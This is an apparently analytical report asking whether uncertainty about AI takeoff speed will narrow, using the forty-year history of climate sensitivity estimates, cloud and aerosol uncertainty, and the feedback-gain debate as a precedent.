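# Whether uncertainty about AI takeoff speed will narrow, judged by the history of climate sensitivity

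## What climate sensitivity and takeoff speed measure

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in Earth's average surface temperature after the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, still gave that range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C only in 2021.

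AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they come to do all of it, progress could speed up, because each better system would also be a better researcher. Takeoff speed measures how fast that would happen, and serious forecasts range from superhuman AI within months to no takeoff at all. Climate scientists worked on climate sensitivity for forty years before the estimated range changed, and this report asks whether AI forecasters should expect the same.

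### The warming from doubled carbon dioxide

The basic physics fits on one line. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, describe the planet's heat budget with an equation that, with k for their λ, reads:

C · dT/dt = F − kT

T is how far the average temperature has risen above its starting level. F is the forcing, measured in watts per square metre. It is the extra heat that an outside change, such as added greenhouse gas, puts into the climate system. The term kT is the extra heat that the warmed planet sends back to space, at k watts per square metre for each degree of warming. C is the heat capacity, mostly the ocean's, and it governs how long the temperature takes to respond.

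While F is larger than kT, Earth gains heat and T climbs. Once the two are equal the warming stops, which happens at T = F/k. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, so

climate sensitivity ≈ 4/k

A k of 1.6 gives a climate sensitivity of 2.5 °C, and a k of 1 gives 4 °C. These values match the two ends of the IPCC's 2021 range. The forcing is easier to estimate than k. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues put it at 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 IPCC assessment.

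The trouble is mostly in k. A warmer planet radiates more heat, and if nothing else happened k would be large and the warming modest. But other things do happen. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Ice melts and uncovers darker sea and ground, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds thin out, thicken or move. Each of these is a feedback, meaning a change that the warming causes and that then adds to the warming or holds it back. Feedbacks that add to it make k smaller. Clouds are the worst of them to pin down, and Forster and colleagues name them as the largest contributor to the overall uncertainty. (Climate papers use various letters for k, and some reverse its sign. The 2021 chapter does both.)

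The definition also excludes some processes. It takes the concentration of carbon dioxide as given, so extra carbon released by a dying forest does not count. It also leaves out changes in the great ice sheets, which may need several thousand years to respond. The "eventual" warming takes centuries, so nobody has observed it directly. Researchers estimate it by converting results from shorter or messier episodes. The choice of which processes to include can affect the width of the range. Forster and colleagues included some extra ones, such as changes in vegetation, and found that these roughly cancelled out in the central estimate but still affected the uncertainty around it.

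In IPCC usage, a "likely" range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. The chance that the value lies outside can therefore be as high as one in three, which is more than most people would take "likely" to mean. The same 2021 assessment gave 2 to 5 °C as its "very likely" range, at 90%. Papers on AI often quote 95% intervals, which will look wide beside a likely range even when the two express similar knowledge.

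### Takeoff speed has several definitions

Takeoff speed has no definition as settled as climate sensitivity's. The classic one, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds both endpoints hard to pin down. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use a less demanding definition of it. They therefore measure takeoff from an earlier point and report a longer one. Two forecasters could expect the same events in the same months and still give figures that differ by years.

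Other writers have picked milestones that are easier to recognise. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate 100%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the dates of an "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, and of superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a milestone between those two, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

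Takeoff speed can also be expressed as a rate, without an end point. For example, AI systems might take over the research and make as much progress in one year as would have taken five at the earlier pace. The rate depends on what counts as progress. If better software and more computing power each account for half of AI progress, and the stock of chips is fixed, then making three years of total progress in one year would require six years' worth of software progress.

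AI companies can apply a rate of this kind to the present as an acceleration factor, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic, for example, uses one in its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), acceleration is "dramatic" under the policy when capability progress reaches twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. An acceleration factor of two today could be followed by either a very fast takeoff or a slow one.

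In her February essay, Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology (batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft). She supposes that AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields from 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the human pace of the past two decades, each calendar year would then bring. On the view she calls fast takeoff, AI accelerates its own development for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then the resulting AI produces centuries of invention in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback needs robots, factories and chip plants as well as software, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many people who doubt that AI is an extreme danger hold neither view. Cotra suspects that they expect automated science to speed research up modestly, or perhaps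 only to keep it from slowing down.

These measures can give different takeoff speeds for the same future. During the first months of Cotra's fast scenario, a forecaster tracking AI capability would see explosive growth, while one tracking batteries would see nothing unusual. The gap could also last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but the wider range of work that drives economic output does not speed up to match.

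The definitions all concern how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Any figure for that speed is nearly meaningless unless the reader knows which start and end points it uses.

### An outcome and two of its inputs

Takeoff speed is an outcome that would depend on many things, just as the time a new driver takes to go from passing the driving test to winning a professional race depends on things like the car and the training. One could forecast that time directly, by asking people who know racing, or estimate it by studying the things it depends on. Researchers on takeoff do both, and much of the second kind of work concerns two inputs.

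One input is how much capability rises with compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Economists express such relationships as elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that results when one input changes by one percent and the others stay fixed. For example, the power a car needs to overcome air resistance grows roughly with the cube of its speed, so the elasticity of its top speed to engine power is about one third. One percent more power gives about 0.33% more speed, and doubling the power gives only 26% more, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. Doubling the power would double the speed if the elasticity were 1 and quadruple it if the elasticity were 2.

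AI capability is harder to measure than top speed because it has no standard unit like kilometres per hour. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points to that score. They take the exponential of the score as their measure of capability, which gives a compute-to-capability elasticity of about 6.5. If they used the score itself, the elasticity would be about 0.04 at a score of 150. Both figures describe the same facts about AI, so an elasticity means little unless the scale is stated, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the size of theirs depends on the scale.

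This elasticity matters even if nobody buys another chip. When researchers find a training method that reaches the same capability with half the computation, a company with a fixed stock of chips benefits, on the simplest assumption, as much as it would from doubling its training compute. So the response to compute also indicates the value of better software.

The other input is the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose engineers have spent 1,000 hours improving a car's fuel economy. If the next 1,000 hours double the distance the car travels on a litre, returns are 1. If that doubling takes another 3,000 hours instead, the total has doubled twice, from 1,000 to 4,000 hours, for one doubling of fuel economy, so returns are 0.5. Each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, because people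 find the easy ones first.

A software intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through software improvements alone, on existing hardware (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). Once AI does the research, more efficient software allows more research on the same chips. Progress accelerates if returns are above 1, meaning that each doubling of research more than doubles software efficiency, and slows if they are below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That interval includes both accelerating and slowing progress, and in his model efficiency is only one of two conditions that an explosion has to meet.

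The compute-to-capability elasticity is the AI quantity most similar in form to climate sensitivity. Climate sensitivity is measured in degrees of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, and the elasticity in index points per doubling of compute. Takeoff speed is more like the date on which the world passes some temperature, which depends on climate sensitivity and much else. Someone could therefore learn the elasticity quite precisely and still be unsure of takeoff speed.

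### What would count as narrowing

People who ask whether uncertainty will narrow may have any of three things in mind, and the three don't always go together.

The most visible form of narrowing is a smaller published range, as happened with climate sensitivity in 2021. But an author can also shrink a range by leaving out a source of uncertainty. Sherwood and Forest criticize several later climate studies for this, because their stated uncertainty covered noise in the data but not the chance that the model used to interpret the data was wrong. Earlier studies had done the same, and some had reached barely overlapping ranges from essentially the same evidence, which showed that at least some of those ranges were too narrow.

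AI forecasting may already have an example of this. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Unlikely outcomes do happen, and the 1.7 is a rough inference, but the simpler explanation is that the forecast was too narrow. Lifland and colleagues then looked for what was wrong with their model.

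Narrowing can also mean that experts disagree less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction and review, finds that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. More data would not obviously fix that. Agreement is also weak evidence of knowledge, since a group can converge because its members read the same report.

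Uncertainty can also narrow in the sense that a range stays the same but researchers have better reasons to be confident in it. This sense is the easiest to miss because a plot of the range's end points would show no change. The 1979 committee had two early climate models and its own judgement about what they neglected. The IPCC later kept the same range and attached a stated probability to it, and by 2013 researchers also had temperature records and evidence from ancient climates.

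This kind of confidence has to rest on evidence that people can examine, which is difficult in practice for AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's staff may now have better grounds for their view than they had before, but outside readers have only METR's word and the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. METR also says that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

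### What one precedent can establish

One historical case cannot supply a base rate. Showing that quantities like climate sensitivity take forty years to pin down would require a sample of them chosen without regard to how they turned out. Climate sensitivity itself would be a poor choice for that sample, because people cite it largely for how long its range stayed the same.

A single case can still show what kept the climate range wide and what narrowed it, and forecasters can look for the same causes in AI. If small errors in the inputs to takeoff grow into large errors in the outcome, as they do for a planet with strong feedbacks, that is a reason to expect uncertainty about takeoff to narrow slowly. Another reason would be the lack of a separate body of evidence to check the rest against, as ancient climates provide for climate sensitivity. Where AI doesn't share these causes, the forty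 years of climate research are no guide to how quickly uncertainty about takeoff will narrow.

The AI quantities may change as AI research progresses, whereas the planet's k shifts somewhat as the climate warms but does not depend on the progress of climate research. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that their elasticities stay constant, and they think the boost that better models give to AI research has been growing recently. A careful estimate from 2024 data could therefore have been right about 2024 and still mislead someone planning for 2027.

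## Why the climate sensitivity range stayed wide from 1979 to 2013

The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C came from a five-day meeting at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979 and some weeks of consultation afterward. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the chairman, and climate scientists still call the resulting report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa et al., 1979), the Charney report. It relied mainly on five computer simulations, three from Syukuro Manabe's group at a US government laboratory in Princeton and two from James Hansen's group at NASA. Only one of the five had been published. In the simulations, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the planet by about 2 to 3.9 °C.

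The committee looked for errors in each group's models. Hansen's models carried moisture too high in the atmosphere and had snow and ice too close to the equator, and both faults exaggerate the warming. Manabe's models mostly had the opposite faults. The committee therefore took the lowest Manabe result, 2 °C, as a lower bound and the more realistic of the two Hansen results, 3.5 °C, as an upper bound. These were "at best informed guesses". It then subtracted only 0.5 °C from the lower bound because it had found no strong cooling feedback that the models had missed, and added 1 °C to the upper bound because high clouds were so uncertain. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A rougher calculation with simple models gave almost the same range, 1.6 to 4.5 °C.

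By 1990 there were more models, and their results ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, with most close to 4 °C. A few newer models with more detailed clouds gave lower values. The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* (1990) concluded that these results gave no reason to alter "the previously accepted range". The panel chose 2.5 °C as a best estimate for its projections, partly because the warming of the past century looked small.

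The range also stayed the same in the reports of 1995 and 2001. It first changed when the IPCC (2007) raised the lower end to 2 °C and gave about 3 °C as the most likely value. This was also the first range with a defined probability. In 2001 the IPCC had called the range "likely", but only in the everyday sense. In 2013 it put the lower end back to 1.5 °C and gave no best estimate, because the different kinds of evidence did not agree on one, according to a footnote quoted by Pearce (2013).

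| Report | Range (°C) | Stated chance that the range holds the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | None defined; the authors wrote of a "probable error" of 1.5 °C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | None |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | None |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | "Likely", with no defined meaning |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | At least 66%, and over 90% that the value is above 1.5 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | At least 66%, with under 5% for values below 1 and under 10% for values above 6 |

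### Clouds too small to compute

Clouds were the largest source of disagreement between the models. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the average temperature, humidity and so on in each one. In two of Manabe's three simulations, the boxes were about 500 km across. Individual clouds are far smaller, so modellers need a rule that uses these averages to estimate how much cloud each box contains. Charney and colleagues thought the existing rules were very crude. They also saw that a rule adjusted to reproduce today's clouds might still respond wrongly to more carbon dioxide.

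Small errors in these rules matter because clouds have two large and opposite effects. They reflect sunlight, which cools the planet, and they trap heat, which warms it. By the committee's figures, 1% more cloud at every level would reduce absorbed sunlight by 0.9 watts per square metre and heat lost to space by 0.5. The net cooling of 0.4 would cancel a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The early models differed even in the direction of some changes. As the simulated world warmed, high cloud near the equator decreased in one of Manabe's simulations and increased in both of Hansen's, probably because the two groups used different rules for rising storm clouds.

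Faster computers helped less than one might expect. Scientific American's *The Most Important Number in Climate Change* (2015) describes models with boxes of 10,000 square kilometres, about one twenty-fifth the area of Manabe's. Each box was still 5,000 times the area of a thundercloud that rains on two square kilometres. Modellers also kept adding processes, such as vegetation and sea ice. Jonny Williams and Georgia Rose Grant explain in an article for the University of Reading that each addition made the models more realistic but brought its own uncertainty.

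The IPCC's 1990 report expected slow progress. It said the time needed to narrow the uncertainties would depend on advances in computing and in modelling small-scale processes over the next 10 to 15 years, and it warned that research might uncover new areas of ignorance. It estimated that clouds alone made the size of the warming uncertain by a factor of two. In 2007 the IPCC still named clouds, especially low clouds, as the main reason models differed.

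### One warming, many sensitivities

When models disagree, researchers can check them against the warming that has already happened. Around 2000 climate scientists began to do this in earnest. The heat budget equation shows what they needed to know. Let N be the heat that the planet is currently gaining, nearly all of which goes into the ocean. Then F − kT = N, so k = (F − N)/T, and

climate sensitivity ≈ 4T/(F − N)

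Thermometers measure T, the warming so far. The forcing F is harder to determine because it includes the effects of aerosols as well as greenhouse gases. Aerosols are fine particles in the air, many of them formed from the sulphur in smoke. They reflect sunlight and make clouds more reflective, which cancels an unknown part of the greenhouse forcing.

Suppose that the world has warmed by 0.8 °C, that greenhouse gases add 3 watts per square metre, and that the ocean is taking up 0.6. (These are round numbers, but realistic ones for the mid-2000s.) Climate sensitivity then depends on the aerosols:

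| Aerosol cooling (W/m²) | Net forcing F | F − N | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 °C |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 °C |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 6.4 °C |

Every row of the table has the same observed warming. A climate that responds weakly under fairly clean air fits that warming as well as one that responds very strongly while aerosol pollution offsets most of the greenhouse warming. Better thermometers would hardly help, because a 5% error in the observed warming changes the middle estimate of sensitivity by only 0.16 °C, whereas an extra half a watt per square metre of aerosol cooling doubles it. In 2007 the IPCC could not rule out a sensitivity of 6 °C or more because aerosol cooling at the top of its uncertainty range would have cancelled most of the twentieth century's greenhouse forcing.

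Researchers also couldn't go back and take the missing measurements. F is a change since preindustrial times, and Sherwood and Forest point out that there are essentially no observations of aerosols in the preindustrial atmosphere.

Ocean heat uptake added to the uncertainty. Charney's committee suspected that earlier work had badly underestimated how much heat the water below the surface layer could absorb. It estimated that the ocean's effective heat capacity over a few decades was nearly ten times that of the surface layer alone, enough to delay warming by decades. In the table's middle row, an ocean heat uptake of 0.8 instead of 0.6 would raise the estimated sensitivity from 3.2 to 4 °C.

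The delay also makes high sensitivity especially hard to detect, because a more sensitive planet takes longer to reach its final temperature. The IPCC calculated in 1990 that, under steadily rising forcing, a planet with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C would at any time have reached about 50% of the warming that the forcing to date would eventually cause, compared with about 80% for a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5 °C. For the same forcing, the planet that is three times as sensitive would so far have warmed less than twice as much (50% of 4.5 is 2.25, and 80% of 1.5 is 1.2). An error of a factor of two in the forcing, which aerosols could easily cause, is enough to hide that difference.

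These problems mostly affected the upper end of the range. By 2007 most studies of past warming had found that sensitivity was very unlikely to be below 1.5 °C, but those that allowed for all the important uncertainties could not rule out values above 4.5 °C. Some researchers argued that feedback makes a wide range unavoidable.

### Ancient climates and the limits of a review

Evidence from ancient climates avoided both difficulties. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the planet was several degrees colder than now, a far larger change than any in the thermometer record, and it stayed cold long enough for the ocean to adjust. Researchers had been estimating climate sensitivity from such episodes since the 1980s.

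Researchers who estimated sensitivity from past climates had to reconstruct both the temperatures and the forcing. They inferred temperatures from proxies, natural records such as the chemistry of fossil shells. They also had to estimate the forcing, because ice sheets, dust and greenhouse gases all differed from today's. According to Sherwood and Forest, many mainstream climate scientists did not fully accept the resulting estimates because they feared errors in the proxies and deep uncertainty about the forcing. They had some grounds for this. The IPCC's 2007 report covered two new studies of the last ice age that gave substantially different results, partly because the researchers had assumed different forcings. The IPCC treated the ice age as support for its range but did not use it to narrow the range.

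Several independent kinds of evidence can narrow a range even if each is imperfect. If three estimates have the same central value and ranges 3 °C wide, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the combined range is 3/√3, or about 1.7 °C wide. IPCC scientists wrote in 2007 that sensitivity was probably better known than any single data set would suggest, because several largely independent kinds of evidence pointed to similar values. But they also reported that there was no established way to merge the studies, which rested on different assumptions, into one probability distribution.

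The IPCC reviews published research and is not permitted to do its own, so its authors could not produce a formal synthesis of all the main evidence themselves. The first was published in 2020. Until then, IPCC authors combined the evidence by judgement.

That became harder as the different methods moved apart. Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*, compiled the studies published since 2000 and found that those based on thermometer records typically gave about 2 °C, while models and ancient climates gave about 3 °C. One influential paper of 2013, by Alexander Otto and sixteen others, put the value at 2 °C with a range of 1.2 to 3.9. Hausfather names low estimates of this kind as one reason why the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range that year. (Later work explained much of the gap by changes in the geographical pattern of warming, which affect the feedbacks.)

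A review panel that does not know which method is wrong has little choice but to cover the results of all of them. Skeptical Science (2014), a website that explains climate research, predicted that the IPCC would keep its range as long as published studies supported both ends. On this account, the range was wide partly because of how the IPCC works. Statistically combining the same studies might have produced a narrower range, although in 2013 the low historical estimates would have shifted it downward.

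### Whether the first number held the later ones in place

Van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley (1998) proposed a social explanation in *Social Studies of Science* for why the range had stayed the same for two decades while climate science changed dramatically. They called the range an "anchoring device", using the term more broadly than psychologists, for whom anchoring is the habit of staying too close to the first number one hears. They argued that modellers, officials and policy analysts all needed a shared figure, and that a stable one let them work together, so scientists kept the numbers and changed what the numbers meant. Lahn, in *Boundary objects*, uses the paper to illustrate boundary objects, which are concepts stable enough for different groups to share although each group understands them in its own way.

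The record up to 1998 fits this rather well. In 1990 the panel asked whether the new models justified changing the old range, rather than what range the evidence supported. The meaning of the range also changed, from an undefined "probable error" in 1979 to no stated probability in 1990. The 17 models in the 1995 report had an average sensitivity of 3.8 °C and a standard deviation of 0.78 °C, yet the accepted range ran from about three standard deviations below that average to less than one above it. Nobody starting from those models alone would have chosen that range, though the small warming observed by then gave some reason to keep the low values.

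The reports of 2007 and 2013 are a fairer test of anchoring because they came after the paper. If the range had been anchored, its lower end should have stayed at 1.5 °C in 2007, but it moved once researchers had new methods and evidence. Low estimates from thermometer records were a documented reason for lowering it again in 2013, though the return to exactly 1.5 °C looks suspicious. The strongest evidence for anchoring is the upper end, which stayed at 4.5 °C in every report from 1979 to 2013.

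Anchoring explains the width of the range poorly, because the evidence itself was that wide. Individual research groups had no duty to keep policymakers and modellers talking to each other, and they had every incentive to publish a narrower estimate. Yet in Hausfather's compilation, their best estimates are scattered over roughly the same 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Habit probably explains why the IPCC kept returning to the same round numbers and needed a strong reason to change them.

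### Progress behind an unchanged range

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, argues that the real uncertainty shrank for decades. He told Hausfather that there was much about the climate that the 1979 committee did not know, and that its estimate of its own uncertainty was "way, way too small". According to him, scientists were also learning how much they had left out, which roughly cancelled the reduction in the published range. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, similarly said in Scientific American that scientists might be as unsure as before, but "on a much more solid footing".

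The defenders of any stagnant field could say this, so we need signs of progress other than the range. Climate scientists had gained evidence from thermometer records and ancient climates, and they had come to understand water vapour better. In 1979 the committee assumed that relative humidity would stay constant as the air warmed. It called this assumption plausible, but models supported it only qualitatively. By 2007 researchers had compared models with measured changes in humidity, including those after volcanic eruptions, and the IPCC estimated the combined effect of water vapour and the temperature profile of the air at about 1 watt per square metre per degree of warming.

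There is also direct evidence that the first range was stated too confidently. Its upper end came from a single simulation plus a margin of 1 °C, and within eleven years some models had exceeded it. But the range that the IPCC adopted in 2021 lies entirely inside the 1979 one, and the committee's central value of 3 °C has held up. One case is not enough to tell whether Charney and his colleagues were lucky or had judged their ignorance better than Dessler thinks. Dessler also said in 2018 that the later range probably overstated the uncertainty, and the first full synthesis supported this two years later, when it roughly halved the range's width.

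If he is right about 1979 as well, the first ranges for takeoff speed are somewhat suspect, because they also come from a few models whose builders had to decide what to leave out. Good research might widen those ranges before it narrows them, and a reader who looked only at the end points would mistake that for failure.

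## How feedback turns a small uncertainty into a large one

In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) argued that the range of estimates is wide because feedbacks amplify uncertainty as well as warming. A small uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore becomes a large uncertainty about total warming. They thought this reason was more fundamental than clouds or chaos. They concluded that foreseeable progress in physics would hardly narrow the range, and they expected the next IPCC report to give much the same range as the 2007 report. *Science* published the paper alongside "Call Off the Quest", a commentary by Myles Allen and David Frame.

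Their formula is correct and explains why very high values were so hard to rule out, but their conclusion about progress mostly doesn't follow from it.

### The gain

If carbon dioxide doubled and no feedback acted, the planet would warm by about 1.2 °C. With feedbacks, that first warming melts ice and moistens the air, which causes more warming, which causes more again. The feedback factor f is the share of the response that comes back as further input. If f is 0.5, the first 1.2 °C leads to another 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.15, and the total approaches 2.4 °C. In general,

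warming = 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = 1.2/(1 − f)

The factor 1/(1 − f) is called the gain, a term Roe and Baker took from electronics. The formula applies to any system that feeds part of its output back in, such as a microphone near its own loudspeaker or, perhaps, AI that does AI research. If f reaches 1, each round of feedback is at least as large as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. In that case the microphone howls, and a planet would keep warming until some other process stopped it.

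This is the earlier formula, 4/k, in another form. Without feedbacks, each degree of warming sends about 3.3 more watts per square metre to space, and feedbacks reduce that to k = 3.3 × (1 − f).

The values of f for separate feedbacks simply add up. Roe and Baker used, among others, a 2006 comparison of climate models by Brian Soden and Isaac Held:

| Feedback | Average f | Standard deviation between models |
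|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and the temperature profile of the air | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Clouds | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reflection from snow and ice | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.13 |

(About two thirds of the values in a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the average. The deviations combine through their squares, so the total is 0.13 and not 0.18.)

The degrees of warming do not add up in this way, because each feedback also amplifies the warming from the others. Water vapour alone would add 0.54 °C to the original 1.2 °C, and clouds alone would add 0.34 °C, but together they add 1.35 °C. Since the warming depends only on the sum of the feedbacks, an error of 0.05 in the small snow and ice feedback changes the estimate as much as an error of 0.05 in the large water vapour feedback.

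### Why the error grows with the square of the gain

Suppose that the true f is larger than the estimate by a small amount e. The extra feedback acts on the whole response, which the gain has already enlarged, and the climate then amplifies the result by the gain again. The estimate of the warming is therefore wrong by about

1.2 × gain² × e

When f is 0.2, an error of 0.01 in f changes the estimated warming by about 0.02 °C. When f is 0.65, close to the average in climate models, the same error changes the estimate by 0.1 °C, and when f is 0.9, by more than 1 °C.

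The same arithmetic makes the range lopsided. In Roe and Baker's typical case, f is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the central estimate is 1.2/0.35, or 3.4 °C. Lowering f by one standard deviation, to 0.52, reduces the estimate by 0.9 °C, to 2.5 °C. Raising f by the same amount, to 0.78, increases it by about 2 °C, to 5.5 °C. At two standard deviations, the estimates are 2 °C on the low side and 13 °C on the high side. A researcher could be equally unsure in both directions about every physical process and still end up with a long tail of high values.

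Roe and Baker tested the formula against published estimates of climate sensitivity. They could closely match the results of about 5,700 runs in the climateprediction.net project, and of several studies that used quite different methods, by adjusting only the average and standard deviation of f. The fit was often worse far out in the tail. On the day the paper was published, RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, pointed out that James Hansen and Michael Schlesinger had published essentially the same mathematical result in the 1980s. It also warned readers against concluding that climate sensitivity was unknowable.

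### Does better physics help?

Roe and Baker were pessimistic largely because they found that the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C, just above the IPCC's range, hardly depends on how well scientists know f. The table shows the calculation for an average f of 0.65.

| Standard deviation of f | Warming one deviation either side | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C | Chance of more than 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
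| 0.30 | 1.8 to 24 °C | 14% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 2.2 to 8 °C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 2.5 to 5.5 °C | 20% | 6% |
| 0.065 | 2.9 to 4.2 °C | 10% | 0.1% |

(The last column includes the cases in which f is 1 or more and the formula gives no answer.)

They are right in the first three rows, where the uncertainty in f falls by more than half and the chance of 4.5 to 8 °C goes up. The last column shows that the extra probability comes from above 8 °C. As knowledge improves, these extreme values become less likely, and some of their probability moves down into the interval. At first this makes up for what the interval loses at its lower end. Once hardly any probability is left above 8 °C, the interval's probability can only fall, and it halves between the third and fourth rows. Roe and Baker plotted deviations from 0.30 down to 0.10, so their graphs ended just before this steep drop.

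Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, accepted that feedback amplifies uncertainty but objected mainly to using a fixed interval to measure how wide a distribution is. The chance that a dart lands in one particular ring some way from the bullseye is a similarly poor measure of a player's aim. Beginners rarely hit that ring because their darts land all over the wall, and experts rarely hit it because their darts land closer to the bullseye. Players in between hit it most often, and many of them have about the same chance of doing so, even as practice improves their aim.

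Hannart and colleagues found that the spread in warming is roughly proportional to the spread in f when both are measured in an ordinary way, such as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. At an f of 0.65 the multiplier is 9.8 °C, which is 1.2 °C times the square of the gain. The relation is steeper for larger spreads. Because of this amplification, learning more about f can narrow the range of warming substantially. In the table, halving the deviation in f from 0.13 to 0.065 reduces the width of the band from 3 °C to 1.3 °C.

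Halving the deviation is also less far-fetched than it may sound. In the comparison by Soden and Held, nearly all of the disagreement comes from clouds. If researchers had halved the cloud deviation and learned nothing about the other feedbacks, the total would have dropped from 0.13 to about 0.075. (These figures measure disagreement between models, which could all be wrong in the same way.)

### The reply from Roe and Armour

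Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, defended the theory by asking what it would take to make the distribution of climate sensitivity symmetric. They measured asymmetry by dividing the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the median to the 5th, which gives a ratio of 1 for a symmetric distribution. In the standard case, where f has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the median is 3.4 °C and the 90% range is 2.1 to 8.6 °C, so the ratio is 4. Halving the standard deviation lowers the ratio to about 2, but reaching 1 through better knowledge of f alone would require shrinking the standard deviation about ten-thousandfold.

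Roe and Armour also showed that the long tail does not depend on climate models. From thermometer and ocean records, they took a warming of 0.76 ± 0.11 °C and a net forcing, after subtracting the heat going into the ocean, of 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre. These figures give a median of 3 °C and a 90% range of 1.5 to 12.1 °C, so the top of the range is about six times as far from the median as the bottom. The tail is long because aerosol cooling was so uncertain that the data allowed for a net forcing close to zero. Roe and Armour argued that this is the same uncertainty as that in the feedback factor f, because the observed warming links the two, and anyone unsure about aerosol cooling must also be unsure about the feedbacks. They therefore rejected Hannart and colleagues' description of the earlier result as a mathematical artefact with no connection to climate.

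That is a fair answer about the distribution's shape, but Hannart and colleagues had asked about its width, and a lopsided range can still be narrow. With a deviation of 0.065, the 90% range is 2.6 to 4.9 °C, which still leans toward high values but is only about a third as wide as before. Roe and Armour accept that the range shrinks but insist that the probability above 4.5 °C stays "stubbornly persistent". In the table, that probability falls slowly at first, from 39% to 34% to 26%, and then drops to 10%.

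### Is a bell curve in f reasonable?

A bell curve has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to an f of 1 or more. With a deviation of 0.30, that probability is 12%. Earth's f cannot be that high, because the climate would have been unstable before anyone burned coal. In their supplement, Roe and Baker therefore cut the curve off at 0.85, which excludes any warming above 8 °C, and found that the chance of more than 5 °C still barely depended on the deviation. This holds over the range they examined. With the cut-off, the chance is between 14% and 16% for deviations of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.13, but only 4% for 0.065. The impossible values are a flaw in the bell curve, but removing them doesn't change what is right in the argument or where it fails.

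The supplement also shows that part of the tail in some published studies came from a choice the researchers made before they looked at any data. Many of these studies were Bayesian, which means the researchers started with a probability for each possible value and adjusted it to fit the evidence. Roe and Baker's formula is equivalent to starting with all values of f equally likely, which gives a sensitivity of 9 °C a ninth of the weight of 3 °C. Other researchers started with all sensitivities equally likely, so 9 °C had the same weight as 3 °C. They got a fatter tail from the same evidence, and more research on clouds would not have removed that difference.

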